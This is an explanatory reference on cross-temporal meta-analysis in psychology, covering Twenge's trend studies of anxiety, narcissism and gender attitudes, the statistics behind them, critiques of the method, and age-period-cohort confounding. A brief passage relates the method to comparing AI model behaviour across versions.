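# Cross-temporal meta-analysis: how psychological findings change over decades, and what this implies for tracking AI models

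## What it means for a psychological finding to change over decades

Cross-temporal meta-analysis is a method for testing whether psychological results have changed over time. A researcher gathers studies that used the same questionnaire or experiment in different years, takes the average result from each, and checks whether those averages rise or fall with the year of data collection. Much of this work concerns American college students, who are roughly the same age in every decade.

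The results often shift. American students have been answering the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long true-or-false questionnaire about psychiatric symptoms, since the late 1930s. In *Birth cohort increases in psychopathology among young Americans, 1938-2007*, Twenge, Gentile and colleagues compared the scores of 63,706 college students and found large increases in psychopathology. Twenge had already reported a rise in anxiety in *The age of anxiety?* (2000), where the average American child of the 1980s reported more anxiety than child psychiatric patients had in the 1950s. Researchers have also looked for trends in laboratory behavior, such as how often people conform to a group that gives wrong answers in Solomon Asch's experiment.

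The same instrument gives one result in 1955 and another in 2005. People may have changed, but at least four things could produce that difference.

### Four explanations for one trend

The most direct explanation is that people changed, and students in 2005 really do worry more than students in 1955 did. *The age of anxiety?* adopts this reading and looks for causes. Anxiety scores correlated with social indicators such as divorce and crime rates, so Twenge suggested that weaker social connections and a more dangerous environment might be responsible. This is fairly weak evidence about causes, since many things rose in the United States between 1952 and 1993 and any of them would correlate with a rising score. It is also unclear what sort of change took place. Rudolph, Costanza and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Temporal Meta-Analysis*, distinguish the effects of being born at a certain time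 from the effects of current events, which touch people of all ages.

Or the test's meaning may have changed while its wording stayed the same. The Bem Sex Role Inventory, published in 1974, asks people how well a list of adjectives describes them, and scores the answers on a masculine and a feminine scale. Undergraduate women's scores on the masculine scale rose over the following two decades. In 2009 and 2010, 1,075 undergraduates sorted the same adjectives into stereotypically male, stereotypically female and neutral for *The American Male and Female 35 Years Later*. Most of the traits that had once counted as male now counted as neutral, so a woman who rated herself highly on those traits was no longer describing herself in terms her classmates associated with men. This shows that "masculine" had become a poor name for what the scale measured. It doesn't show that women understood the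 adjectives themselves differently, so the rise in their self-ratings may well be genuine.

A third possibility is that the mix of participants changed. In an invented example, students from wealthy families average 10 points on a questionnaire and students from poorer families average 14. If a college's samples are 90% wealthy in 1955, the overall average is 10.4. If they are 50% wealthy in 2005, it is 12. The overall average has risen by 1.6 points even though neither group's average has changed. Statisticians call this a composition effect. University enrollment has changed a great deal since the 1950s, so composition effects could contribute to almost any trend in student samples.

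Finally, the procedure may have changed. A student might admit symptoms on an anonymous web form but understate them on a signed answer sheet handed to a professor. One experiment may use three actors and another eight, and the experimenter may stay in the room or leave. Two studies can differ in all these ways even if they share a name and a published questionnaire.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and their effects can offset each other. A flat line over fifty years might mean that nothing changed, or that a shift in who took part cancelled out a real increase. Researchers need evidence beyond the averages to tell the explanations apart. If people changed, the change should also appear on other measures of the same trait. A change in meaning should affect some questions more than others. A composition effect should disappear when researchers compare similar participants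 across decades, such as wealthy students with wealthy students, and a procedural effect should disappear among studies that ran the test in the same way.

A new AI model may likewise score differently from its predecessor on a behavioral test because the behavior has changed, because the test no longer measures the same thing, or because the testers have changed their prompts or scoring. AI researchers have an advantage over psychologists because they can sometimes run the old model again under today's conditions.

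### Changes in a level and changes in an effect

Two different quantities can shift over the decades, and people often conflate them. The first is a level, which is the average score of a group. If people took an average of 20 minutes to fall asleep in 1955 and 30 minutes in 2005, the level went up.

The other quantity is the size of an experimental effect, which is the difference between people who received some treatment and a control group who did not. An example is how much longer people take to fall asleep after an evening coffee. Suppose that in 1955 people fell asleep in 20 minutes without coffee and 50 minutes with it, while in 2005 the figures were 20 and 30. The level without coffee is the same in both years, but the effect of coffee has fallen from 30 minutes to 10. If the 2005 figures had instead been 30 and 60, people would be taking 10 minutes longer to fall asleep with or without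 coffee, and the effect would be unchanged.

The distinction between level and effect matters because the four explanations do not apply equally to both. Suppose the clock in the 2005 study added ten minutes to every reading. The level would be ten minutes too high, but the effect would still be right, because both groups would have the same error and subtracting the control group from the treated group would remove it. Comparing effects therefore gives some protection against changes in how a test works, provided the changes alter both groups' scores by the same amount. But the effect also depends on the treatment. If the 2005 experimenters brewed weaker coffee, the effect would shrink even if the drinkers had not changed.

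Most cross-temporal meta-analyses of personality and attitudes track average levels, but the same data can sometimes also show how a difference between groups changes. Twenge (1997) collected 71 samples of American undergraduates who had answered the Attitudes Toward Women Scale between 1970 and 1995. Both women and men moved steadily toward more feminist answers, with no appreciable reversal or slowdown in the 1980s. Although both groups' scores rose throughout the period, the gap between them widened until 1985 and then narrowed. Like an experimental effect, this gap is a difference between two group averages, although no experimenter assigned participants to the groups.

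### The statistical vocabulary

The average, or mean, is the sum of the scores divided by the number of people. Four students who score 13, 19, 21 and 27 have an average of 20.

The standard deviation describes how widely individuals spread around that average. The students' distances from 20 are 7, 1, 1 and 7, and the squares of those distances (49, 1, 1 and 49) average 25. This average is the variance, and its square root, 5, is the standard deviation. Published studies usually divide the sum of the squares by one fewer than the number of people, which makes little difference in large samples.

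A standardized difference is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the average rises from 20 to 22 and the standard deviation is 5, the standardized difference is 2/5, or 0.4. Dividing by the standard deviation lets us compare different questionnaires, since two points mean a lot on a ten-point scale and very little on a scale of several hundred. But the result also depends on how much people's scores vary, so the same two points would give only 0.25 in a population with a standard deviation of 8.

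*The age of anxiety?* reports that anxiety rose by almost a full standard deviation between 1952 and 1993, among both children and college students, which is a big shift by the standards of psychology. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a rise of one full standard deviation places the average person of the later year above about 84 percent of the people of the earlier one. Yet according to the abstract, the change explains only about 20 percent of the variance, and a rough calculation shows why. If two equally large groups have averages one standard deviation apart, each average is half a standard deviation from the midpoint, which adds 0.5 squared, or 0.25, to the total variance. The spread inside the groups adds 1, so the gap accounts for 0.25 out of 1.25, or one fifth. The other four fifths come from differences between people who took the test at the same time, so the year would be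 a poor guide to any one person's anxiety.

A correlation (r) measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 to 1 (they always rise together). In the study of attitudes toward women, Twenge found that a sample's average score correlated with its year at .78 for women and .60 for men. Correlations among sample averages like these tend to be much higher than correlations among individuals, so .78 does not describe how closely individual women's scores tracked the year.

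Meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many studies. Rudolph and colleagues describe the steps as setting criteria for which studies qualify, finding those studies, and extracting their averages, standard deviations and sample sizes. Larger studies then get more weight, because the average of 400 people is a steadier estimate than the average of 40. An ordinary meta-analysis uses these data to estimate the size of an effect, while a cross-temporal meta-analysis uses them to fit a line through the averages by year. Twenge (2009) calls this method a meta-analysis because its data come from journal articles and dissertations by other researchers.

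Moderators and confounds both complicate a trend. A moderator is a characteristic on which a result depends. In the attitudes study, region was a weak moderator, since samples from the American South gave slightly more traditional answers. A confound varies together with the supposed cause and could produce the result by itself. Region would also have been a confound if most of the early samples had come from the South and most of the late ones from elsewhere, because average attitudes would then have become more feminist even if attitudes within each region had stayed the same. Three of the four explanations above (changed meaning, changed participants and changed procedure) are confounds for anyone who wants to know whether people changed.

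### Where the method came from

The idea that psychological findings might hold only for a particular period is older than cross-temporal meta-analysis. In *Social Psychology As History*, Gergen (1973) argued that social psychologists use scientific methods but that their theories mostly reflect the history of their own time. One of his reasons was that psychological knowledge alters the behavior it describes. Theories imply how people ought to behave, knowledge frees people from old habits, and people who value their freedom and individuality resist acting as predicted. For example, a student who has read about group pressure may resist it to avoid behaving as the textbook describes. His other reason was that theories rest on dispositions that people acquire from their culture, so a change in the culture can make a theory false.

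*Comment on Gergen's "Social Psychology as History"* (1975) objected that Gergen might be overemphasizing the effects of psychological enlightenment and people's need to prove themselves free and unique. It tentatively suggested that the processes underlying social behavior may be fairly stable, while the conditions they operate on vary endlessly. For instance, people might always tend to follow those they respect, while the kind of person they respect changes from one generation to the next. The disagreement is partly about what counts as the finding. A shift in an average level is compatible with both positions, because a stable process would also produce one under new conditions. An experimental effect that disappeared under closely matched conditions would be harder to explain if the underlying processes are stable.

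Measuring change over decades requires comparing different people who were the same age at different times. Following the same people is not enough, because they also grow older, and comparing young and old people in a single year mixes age with date of birth. The Association for Psychological Science credits Twenge with devising cross-temporal meta-analysis to make this comparison using questionnaires already in wide use. Rudolph and colleagues trace the method to two papers she published in 1997, one on attitudes toward women and the other on masculine and feminine traits. She presented it as an answer to Gergen's call for a psychology that took account of historical change, and at first called it "a time-lag study of cohort differences", a cohort being a group of people born at about the same time. The name "cross-temporal meta-analysis" seems to have appeared first in her 2000 paper on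 anxiety, and she and W. Keith Campbell described the procedure more fully in a 2001 paper.

The method spread quickly. Twenge and Campbell (2008) reviewed studies of generational differences covering 1.4 million people who had completed personality, attitude or behavior scales since the 1930s. Other researchers used the method to study loneliness, body dissatisfaction, general mental ability, and anxiety in the Chinese military. It was originally described as a way to study "cohort differences", and many of these results were still interpreted that way, with a rise in average scores taken as a difference between generations. Rudolph and colleagues object that this treats year of birth as a more plausible cause than whatever was happening when people took the test, an assumption that cannot be tested with the averages alone.

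## How a trend is calculated from published averages

To begin a cross-temporal meta-analysis, a researcher chooses a questionnaire that psychologists have used for decades and searches the literature for every study that gave it to a particular group, such as American undergraduates. Most of these studies were not designed to study change over time. But a 1974 paper on anxiety and exam results, for example, will usually report the students' average anxiety score, which is almost all the method needs.

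The researcher records each study's average score, standard deviation, number of participants and year of testing. Papers often leave out the year, so the researcher estimates it from the publication date. A constant error in these estimates would not change the slope of the trend. For example, if every paper came out two years after its data were collected, using publication dates would only shift the whole trend two years later.

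The researcher then fits a straight line through the averages, with the year on the horizontal axis and the score on the vertical one. The slope of this regression line is the number of points by which the average rises or falls each year. Larger samples have more influence on the line. In her 1997 papers, Twenge weighted each average by the inverse of its variance (the number of participants divided by the square of the standard deviation), while in 2001 she and Campbell used the number of participants alone. Rudolph and colleagues note that the two schemes usually give similar results.

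The slope is in questionnaire points, so the last step converts it into a standardized change:

d = (predicted average in the last year − predicted average in the first year) / average standard deviation within the studies

The predicted averages are the heights of the line in those two years. Using the line instead of the first and last studies prevents one odd sample in 1952 from determining the result by itself.

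### A worked example with five studies

Suppose five studies gave students the same worry questionnaire, scored from 0 to 50. The numbers are invented.

| Year | Participants | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 100 | 20.0 | 7 |
| 1970 | 200 | 23.0 | 8 |
| 1980 | 400 | 21.5 | 8 |
| 1990 | 200 | 24.0 | 9 |
| 2000 | 100 | 25.0 | 8 |

Weighted by participants, the average year is 1980 and the average score is 22.5. For each study, we multiply the number of participants by the distances of its year from 1980 and its score from 22.5. The 1960 study gives 100 × (−20) × (−2.5) = 5,000. The others give −1,000, 0, 3,000 and 5,000, for a total of 12,000. We then multiply each study's number of participants by the square of its year's distance from 1980, which gives 40,000, 20,000, 0, 20,000 and 40,000, for a total of 120,000. The slope is the first total divided by the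 second, 12,000 / 120,000, or 0.1 points per year.

A line with that slope passing through 22.5 in 1980 is at 20.5 in 1960 and 24.5 in 2000, so the predicted change is 4 points. The five standard deviations average 8, so d = 4/8 = 0.5.

Other reasonable methods would have given slightly different results. Subtracting the actual average for 1960 from that for 2000 gives a change of 5 points, or a d of 0.63. An unweighted regression gives a d of 0.55, because the 1970 and 1990 studies, which differ by one point, no longer count twice as much as the 1960 and 2000 studies, which differ by five. Weighting by inverse variance gives a change of 4.02 points instead of 4.00.

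The 1,000 participants in the example make its result look more certain than it is. If the studies differed only in their year and in who happened to take part, a 95 percent confidence interval for the change would run from about 2 to 6 points. But the averages scatter more widely than those differences would explain. An average of 400 people with a standard deviation of 8 should typically miss the true value by about 0.4 points, and the 1980 average is a full point below the line. If we estimate the uncertainty from the scatter of the five averages, the interval runs from about −2.5 to 10.5 points, so we could not rule out a decline. The precision here is limited more by the number of studies than by the number of people. Rudolph and colleagues calculated that a researcher needs about 25 studies to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.53 between averages and years.

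The calculation also assumes that the trend is a straight line. If worry had risen until 1980 and then fallen back to its old level, the slope and d could both be zero, although students had changed twice. A reader who is given only d, without a plot of the averages, would miss the rise and fall.

### The anxiety study as a model

Twenge's study of anxiety between 1952 and 1993 is probably the best-known application of the method. Rudolph and colleagues use its more than 960 citations to illustrate how quickly the technique spread. The study analyzes college students and children separately because a change in the mix of ages over the years would look like a change in anxiety.

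The rise it found in both groups, almost a full standard deviation over 41 years, is about 0.024 standard deviations per year. The average from a single study of 200 participants is typically off by 0.07 standard deviations by chance, about as much as the trend rises in three years. Two studies from 1970 and 1973 would therefore be of almost no use for measuring the trend, while dozens of studies over four decades can show it clearly.

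Twenge restricted the adult analysis to undergraduates in conventional four-year programs. This made the samples more alike, which increased the chance of detecting a trend. But such students aren't typical of Americans, and their economic circumstances have changed differently from those of the population as a whole. In *The age of anxiety? It depends where you look*, Booth, Sharma and Leader (2015) later examined changes in scores on one widely used anxiety questionnaire from 1970 to 2010 and found that the changes differed from place to place.

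*Acting Like a Baby Boomer?* followed 4,732 participants in the Seattle Longitudinal Study, born between 1883 and 1976, across 50 years. At age 56, people from later cohorts had lower neuroticism, the broad personality trait that includes a tendency to worry. This doesn't refute the rise in anxiety among undergraduates, since the two studies covered different ages and used different samples. But it is further evidence against assuming that anxiety rose among Americans in general.

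### Why averages correlate so strongly with the year

Many cross-temporal meta-analyses report both d and the correlation between average scores and years. In the five-study example, the weighted correlation is 0.75. If the researcher had the answer sheets of all 1,000 students and correlated each student's score with the year of the test, the correlation would be 0.13.

Both figures are correct. Students in every year differ widely in how much they worry, and these differences are much larger than the effect of the year. Averaging cancels most of them out, so the year predicts a study's average fairly well but an individual student's score very badly. A correlation between group averages is called an ecological correlation, and reading it as a fact about individuals is called the ecological fallacy.

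The size of the gap depends on how much the averages scatter. Suppose the average rises steadily by a total of 0.33 standard deviations over the period, with equal numbers of people in every year. The standard deviation of a quantity spread evenly over a range is the range divided by √12, so the trend alone has a standard deviation of 0.33/√12, or about 0.095. Individuals vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation among individuals is 0.095 / √(0.095² + 1²), or a little under 0.10.

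If the study averages typically fall 0.15 standard deviations from the line, the correlation among averages is 0.095 / √(0.095² + 0.15²), or about 0.54. The table gives this reference's own calculations for three amounts of scatter, all with the same rise of 0.33.

| Scatter of study averages around the line | Correlation among averages | Correlation among individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
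| 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The smallest scatter, 0.07, is what chance alone would produce if every study tested 200 people drawn from the same population. A researcher could therefore raise the correlation among averages from 0.30 to 0.81 by finding larger and more uniform studies, even though the people had changed by the same amount. The middle row is very close to the result of the 2008 analysis of narcissism, which reported a correlation of 0.53 and a d of 0.33.

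### Whether d escapes the problem

Trzesniewski, Donnellan and Robins objected in 2008 that cross-temporal meta-analysis relies on ecological correlations and can therefore make a change look larger than it is. Twenge and her coauthors replied that d avoids the ecological fallacy because it divides the predicted change by the standard deviation of individuals. Rudolph and colleagues counter that they know of no mathematical reason why this division should help, and note that Twenge conceded in 2004 that the technique "probably still results in somewhat higher effect sizes."

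The reply is mostly right, because everyone in a study has the same value for the year. A regression on all 1,000 individual scores in the example therefore gives a slope of exactly 0.1 points per year, the same as the regression on the five averages weighted by number of participants. Averaging removes the individual variation around the line, which inflates the correlation but does not change the slope. The numerator of d would still be 4 points if it were calculated from individual scores, and the denominator already measures how much individuals vary.

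Dividing by the standard deviation within studies can inflate d somewhat, which may be what Twenge had in mind. That standard deviation is slightly smaller than the standard deviation of everyone pooled together, since pooling adds the differences between studies. In the example, using the pooled figure of 8.25 instead of 8 lowers d from 0.50 to 0.48. The gap can be wider in practice because students at a single college tend to resemble one another. A questionnaire might have a standard deviation of 8 on each campus and 10 across the country. A rise of 4 points would then give a d of 0.5 by the usual formula and 0.4 using the national standard deviation.

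Dividing a misleading change in average scores by a standard deviation leaves it misleading. If later studies recruited more anxious kinds of students, the line would rise, and d would be that rise measured in standard deviations. The individual answer sheets would show the same slope, so they would help only if they also recorded what kind of student each person was.

Converting d to "variance explained" causes a separate confusion. The 20 percent that *The age of anxiety?* reports would be right if half the participants had taken the test in 1952 and the other half in 1993. If the tests were spread evenly over the 41 years, most people took theirs closer to the middle, where the trend line is near the overall average, and the trend would explain only 1/13 of the variance, or about 8 percent (this reference's own calculation). *Secular Trends and Personality* (2010) cites the 20 percent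 figure for neuroticism and extraversion and contrasts it with an analysis of a large, representative sample of American high-school students that found little evidence of trends. Part of that contrast comes from how the 20 percent was calculated, though 8 percent would still be a much larger trend than "little evidence" suggests.

The ecological fallacy is a more serious danger when researchers look for causes. Twenge correlated average anxiety with national divorce and crime rates. Both variables are averages of things that differ from person to person, and using d does not prevent the fallacy here. Average anxiety could rise along with the divorce rate even if children of divorced parents were no more anxious than their classmates. Checking this would require knowing which children had divorced parents.

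### Differences between studies

The regression accounts only for each study's year and size, but studies usually differ in other ways too. In *Birth Cohort Differences in Self-Esteem, 1988–2008*, Gentile, Twenge and Campbell (2010) examined scores on the Rosenberg Self-Esteem scale, a short questionnaire on which people rate statements about their own worth. They found that scores had risen by 0.78 standard deviations among middle-school students, 0.39 among high-school students and 0.30 among college students. But the college scores rose only in studies that offered four possible answers to each statement, with no midpoint, and did not change in studies that used other answer formats.

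It is unclear which result to believe. Perhaps students whose self-regard had risen slightly still chose the midpoint when there was one, or perhaps the studies with four answers differed in some other way. Either way, the overall trend depends on which formats a researcher includes. If psychologists had gradually moved from one format to another, pooling them could even have produced a trend without any change in the students.

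When studies differ in format, the usual remedy is to add format to the regression as a second predictor. The slope for year then describes how scores changed among studies with the same format. This works as long as both formats occur in early and late years. If every study before 1995 used one format and every later study used the other, no regression could separate the effect of format from the effect of time.

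Researchers can also compare only studies from the same place. *Egos deflating with the Great Recession* (Twenge, Konrath and colleagues, 2021) paired a cross-temporal meta-analysis of narcissism with an analysis within campuses. This removes the effect of permanent differences between colleges, such as their location or the subjects they specialize in. Changes at a college can still affect the results, since it may have become more selective or begun to admit a different kind of student.

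Differences between studies also make the choice of weights more important. Suppose one study tested 10,000 people and another tested 100. Weighting by participants gives the larger study 100 times the influence, so a single huge survey at either end of the period can largely determine the slope. Those weights would be right if chance were the only source of error, but a large sample from one unusual college is still unrepresentative. If studies typically differ by 0.13 standard deviations for reasons other than chance, the best weight is one divided by the sum of 0.13 squared and the study's sampling variance. This method, called a random-effects model, gives the large study only about 1.6 times the weight of the small one.

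### Several studies from the same year

Studies from the same year may have more in common than the date. An economic crisis in October could raise anxiety in every sample collected that autumn. Ten such studies would all lie above the trend line for the same reason, but an ordinary regression treats them as ten separate pieces of evidence. Rudolph and colleagues call this a problem of non-independence and write that, to their knowledge, no cross-temporal meta-analysis had acknowledged it. They avoided it in their own simulation by generating only one study per year.

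Suppose a third of the variance of study averages around the trend line comes from influences shared by all studies in a given year. Ten studies from that year then provide only as much information about the trend as 10 / (1 + 9 × 1/3) = 2.5 independent ones. If the analysis treats all ten as independent, the estimated slope may still be right, but its margin of error will be too small, and a run of bad years near the end of the period could be mistaken for a statistically significant trend.

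Researchers can account for dependence between studies from the same year by averaging each year's studies before fitting the trend line, or by using a model that gives each year its own random deviation from the line. Samples from the same laboratory, college or paper need similar treatment.

### Publication bias

Journals have long preferred statistically significant results, meaning results that would be unlikely if there were no real effect. This directly biases an ordinary meta-analysis, because when studies that found no effect go unpublished, the published ones overstate the effect.

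A questionnaire's average is less exposed to publication bias. The 1974 paper on anxiety and exam results was published because of the relationship between the two, and no editor would have cared whether the students' average anxiety was 21 or 23. Most of the averages Twenge used were by-products of other research, which is a strength of the method. Any bias would distort the trend only if it changed over time. An error that raises every average by one point raises the whole line but doesn't change its slope.

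This protection has limits. Once a trend becomes controversial, the average may be a paper's main subject, and a striking rise is easier to publish than no change. Researchers may also leave out averages that look odd to them. Some studies choose participants for their high or low scores, so if screening students this way became more common, the averages could shift even without publication bias.

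The protection against publication bias largely disappears when the quantity is an experimental effect. Suppose the true effect of some treatment is 0.2 standard deviations in every decade, and journals publish only significant results in the expected direction. With 50 people in each group, an observed effect must be about 0.39 to reach significance, so only overestimates are published, and they average about 0.50. If later researchers put 500 people in each group, most studies reach significance and the published effects average about 0.21. A meta-analyst would see the average published effect fall by more than half, although the true effect never changed. These figures were calculated for this report. The bias matters for experiments such as Asch's, where the published result is often an effect that researchers set out to demonstrate.

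### A simulation that found large errors

Rudolph and colleagues tried to test the calculation itself. They programmed a computer to draw samples from a population in which they had fixed the true change, ran a cross-temporal meta-analysis on the samples, and compared the estimated change with the true one. They varied four things:

- the number of studies, K, which was 25 or 50, with one study per year
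- the number of participants in each study, N, which was 200 or 400
- the standard deviation of individual scores, σ, which was 0.5, 1 or 1.5
- the yearly change, J, which took eleven values from 0.001 to 0.050 standard deviations

For each of the 132 combinations, they divided the estimate by the true change, so a perfect result would be 1. The ratios ran from about 0.65 to 8.4. The method seemed to overestimate change when σ was small and underestimate it when σ was large. They concluded that researchers should be highly skeptical of the practice.

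Most of the reported error comes from a mismatch of units, according to this reference's own check of the paper's formulas and results. The paper defines the true change as J × K × σ. But J is already in standard deviations, so J × K is the total change in standard deviations, and multiplying it by σ converts it to points on the questionnaire. The estimate d is a number of points divided by the standard deviation, so it is in standard deviations. The ratio of d to the true change therefore compares standard deviations with points. Even a flawless method would give a ratio near 1/σ, which is 2 when σ is 0.5 and 0.67 when σ is 1.5. The two units coincide only when σ equals 1, and the paper reports that the method was most accurate under those conditions.

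In the case with 25 studies of 200 people, a σ of 0.5 and a J of 0.050, the paper finds an apparent overestimate of 100 percent because it compares an estimate in standard deviations with a true change in points. The population average rises by 0.050 × 0.5 = 0.025 points per year, so the paper's formula gives a true change of 0.025 × 25 = 0.625 points. The estimate is 1.252 standard deviations, and the paper reports the ratio of the two as 2.004. One standard deviation is half a point, so 0.625 points is 1.25 standard deviations. There are only 24 yearly steps between the first study and the 25th, so the change that d should recover is 24 × 0.050 = 1.20 standard deviations, which makes the estimate about 4 percent too high.

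The next table repeats this for several conditions, including those with the highest and lowest ratios.

| K | N | σ | J | "True" change in the paper | True change in standard deviations | Estimate (d) | Ratio in the paper | Ratio in matching units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.625 | 1.200 | 1.252 | 2.004 | 1.04 |
| 50 | 200 | 1.5 | 0.050 | 3.750 | 2.450 | 2.425 | 0.647 | 0.99 |
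| 25 | 400 | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.625 | 0.600 | 0.624 | 0.998 | 1.04 |
| 25 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.105 | 8.397 | 4.4 |

In the full results, the estimates for any given K, N and J are identical at all three values of σ, and only the supposed true change differs. This is how d should behave, because σ depends partly on how a researcher chooses to score a test. Doubling the points for each answer, for example, would double both the standard deviation and the change in points, so d would stay the same.

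Rudolph and colleagues also tested statistically which of the four settings produced the errors, and only σ was significant. On average, the estimate was 0.468 above the supposed truth when σ was 0.5 and 0.473 below it when σ was 1.5. The unit mismatch would produce almost exactly these errors. J × K averages 0.94 across all the conditions, so changing σ by 0.5 in either direction moves the supposed truth by half of that, or 0.47.

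The mismatch leads to odd conclusions about real research. The simulation paper suggests that a study of Chinese military personnel may have misestimated a rise in anxiety because scores had a large standard deviation, about 8 points on an 80-point scale. That study reported a d of 0.88 for state anxiety, which is how anxious people feel at the moment. By the simulation's formula, the true change would be about 7, roughly eight times the estimate. That would be absurdly large if it meant 7 standard deviations, but it is a change of 7 points, which equals the 0.88 standard deviations the study reported.

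Matching the units reduces the ratio of 8.4 only to 4.4, and the remaining gap comes from chance error. At a J of 0.001, the true change over the whole period is 0.024 standard deviations. Each average of 200 people has a chance error of about 0.07, so a line through 25 such averages will tilt a little even if nothing has changed. The typical tilt from the first year to the last is about 0.05 standard deviations up or down, twice the true change. The estimate of 0.105 is too high by 0.08, which is not an unusual chance error. It looks large only because the ratio divides by a number close to zero. With 50 studies of the same size and the same J, the estimate is 0.050 and the true change is 0.049.

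Bias is an error that persists when one repeats a procedure many times, and the results don't show that this error would persist. In the condition with 25 studies of 200 people, the estimate rises by 0.117 each time J rises by 0.005, with none of the irregularity that fresh random samples would introduce. The simulation seems to have used the same random samples for all eleven values of J, so one unlucky draw affected the entire column. Anyone can check for bias by running the published code with σ removed from the formula for the true change and averaging the estimates over thousands of new samples.

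The corrected comparison supports the arithmetic of d, but only under very favorable conditions. Every simulated study drew at random from the same population, the trend was a straight line, and the studies differed only in year and sampling error. Under those conditions, 25 studies of 200 people each give d a standard error of about 0.05. If the averages scatter by 0.15 standard deviations, as in the earlier example, the standard error doubles to 0.10, and a d of 0.33 would have a confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.5. The simulation also doesn't address the more basic objection that even a perfect estimate of the change can't show whether it was caused by when people were born or when they took the test.

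## Why age, period and cohort cannot be fully separated

Suppose a psychologist gives a worry questionnaire to 20-year-old students in 1985 and to another group of 20-year-old students in 2005, and the average rises from 22 points to 25. Both groups are the same age, so aging can't explain the rise. But the groups answered the questionnaire in different years and were also born in different years, 1965 and 1985.

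An age effect is a difference due to how old people are. If people worry less once they have settled into a job and a family, 40-year-olds will score lower than 20-year-olds in any year. A period effect is due to when people take the test. A wave of bad economic news in 2005 might have worried everyone, including the students' parents. A cohort effect is due to when people were born. People who grew up in the 1990s might be more anxious throughout their lives than people who grew up in the 1970s. Either a period effect or a cohort effect could produce the three-point rise among students.

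### The algebra

If each effect is a straight line, a person's expected score is

y = constant + a·age + p·period + c·cohort

where a, p and c are slopes in points per year. A person's year of birth is the year of the test minus their age, so cohort = period − age. Substituting this gives

y = constant + a·age + p·period + c·(period − age)

y = constant + (a − c)·age + (p + c)·period

The three slopes appear only in the combinations a − c and p + c, so a regression can estimate these two quantities but not the individual slopes. If everyone is 20, the age term is constant and only p + c can be estimated. A cross-temporal meta-analysis of students estimates this sum, which in the example is 3 points over 20 years, or 0.15 points per year.

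Testing other ages helps less than one might expect. Suppose the psychologist had also tested 40-year-olds in both years.

| | Aged 20 | Aged 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 22 | 20 |
| 2005 | 25 | 23 |

Very different histories fit these invented averages.

| History | Age slope (a) | Period slope (p) | Cohort slope (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cohort effect | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0 |
| No age effect | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
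| No period effect | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 |

If there is no cohort effect, people worry less as they age, but later periods make people of every age more worried. If there is no period effect, people worry slightly more as they age, and each cohort is more worried than the one before. Every row reproduces all four averages exactly. Adding any amount to a and c and subtracting it from p gives another set of slopes that fits just as well, so a larger sample would not help. Bell (2020) calls these combinations a "line of solutions" in *Age Period Cohort analysis*. The data rule out every combination off the line, so knowing one slope would be enough to work out the other two.

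Experimenters usually isolate a cause by changing it while holding everything else constant. Bell points out that doing this with age, period or cohort would require a time machine or a technology for changing people's ages.

The problem affects only the straight-line part of each effect. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) notes that statisticians have known since at least 1983 that they can estimate bends and jumps without special assumptions. A curved cohort effect, for example, includes the term cohort², which equals period² − 2·age·period + age². No sum of an age effect and a period effect can reproduce the middle term, because it multiplies age by period. Bell describes a study of twentieth-century mortality in several countries, which found period effects from the world wars and cohort effects from the 1919 flu pandemic.

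But a study of a single age can't separate even the bends in a trend. If 20-year-old students' scores turn upward in 1998, the cause could be something that happened that year or something about people born in 1978. A second age group would help, because an event in 1998 should affect 10-year-olds and 20-year-olds in the same year, whereas a change that began with people born in 1978 should appear among 10-year-olds in 1988 and among 20-year-olds in 1998. Twenge's anxiety study had separate trends for children and college students, so in principle it allows this comparison.

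Student samples also hold age only roughly constant. Rudolph and colleagues object that students range in age from about 18 to 22 and that personality changes during a degree. The resulting error is probably small in most cases. If the average age of the samples in our example had risen by a year between 1985 and 2005, the measured rise would have been 2.9 points instead of 3.

### Twenge's argument that the change is mostly generational

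The 2008 analysis of narcissism by Twenge and her coauthors acknowledges that it can't tell a generational effect from a period effect. It nonetheless concludes that much of the shift was probably generational. The reasoning, which Rudolph and colleagues quote, runs roughly as follows:

1. Traits such as social dominance are fairly stable after young adulthood.
2. Later events therefore have little influence on them, and a person's level depends mostly on what happened in their youth.
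3. Surveys that test all ages at once find less narcissism among older adults, as we would expect if each cohort were more narcissistic than the last.
4. So much of the rise among students is due to when they were born.

The claim about later events is only implicit in the passage, but the argument needs it.

The gap between old and young in a survey equals a − c. If traits are stable, a is about zero, and we can work out c from the gap. For the invented worry scores, this assumption selects the row with no age effect, where two thirds of the students' rise is generational. This is a legitimate way to choose a point on the line, but the result depends on the value of a. If people lose 0.10 points a year as they get older, aging explains the whole gap in the survey and the entire rise among students is a period effect.

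Rudolph and Zacher objected in 2017 that generational research assumes people's traits become rigid with age, although personality continues to change. Rudolph and colleagues cite a 2006 meta-analysis by Roberts, Walton and Viechtbauer, which combined studies that followed the same people and found that average traits change in distinct patterns over the life course. This is a serious objection because the argument requires averages to stay constant, not just people's ranks. The most dominant people at 25 could still be the most dominant at 50 after everyone's score had fallen. Even a flat average among people followed for decades would be ambiguous, because a decline with age could cancel out a rise due to the times.

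The other objection is that current conditions affect scores. The evidence is more mixed. Rudolph and colleagues cite research showing that people's narcissism varies from moment to moment, an experiment that temporarily activated feelings of entitlement, and effects of flu epidemics, clock changes and college basketball tournaments on behavior at work. These results show that people respond to their circumstances, but short-lived swings would create a trend only if they built up in one direction for twenty years. Rudolph and colleagues also cite a 2014 paper by Bianchi linking narcissism to unemployment. But its title, *Entering adulthood in a recession tempers later narcissism*, sounds more like a description of a cohort effect, which fits Twenge's emphasis on youth fairly well.

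Baltes, Reese and Lipsitt shared that emphasis when they proposed in 1980 that historical events influence people most between the ages of 10 and 40. Rudolph and colleagues find the idea intuitive but note that nobody has tested it. It would also only partly support Twenge's view, since someone who is 35 during a crisis would still be in the sensitive range.

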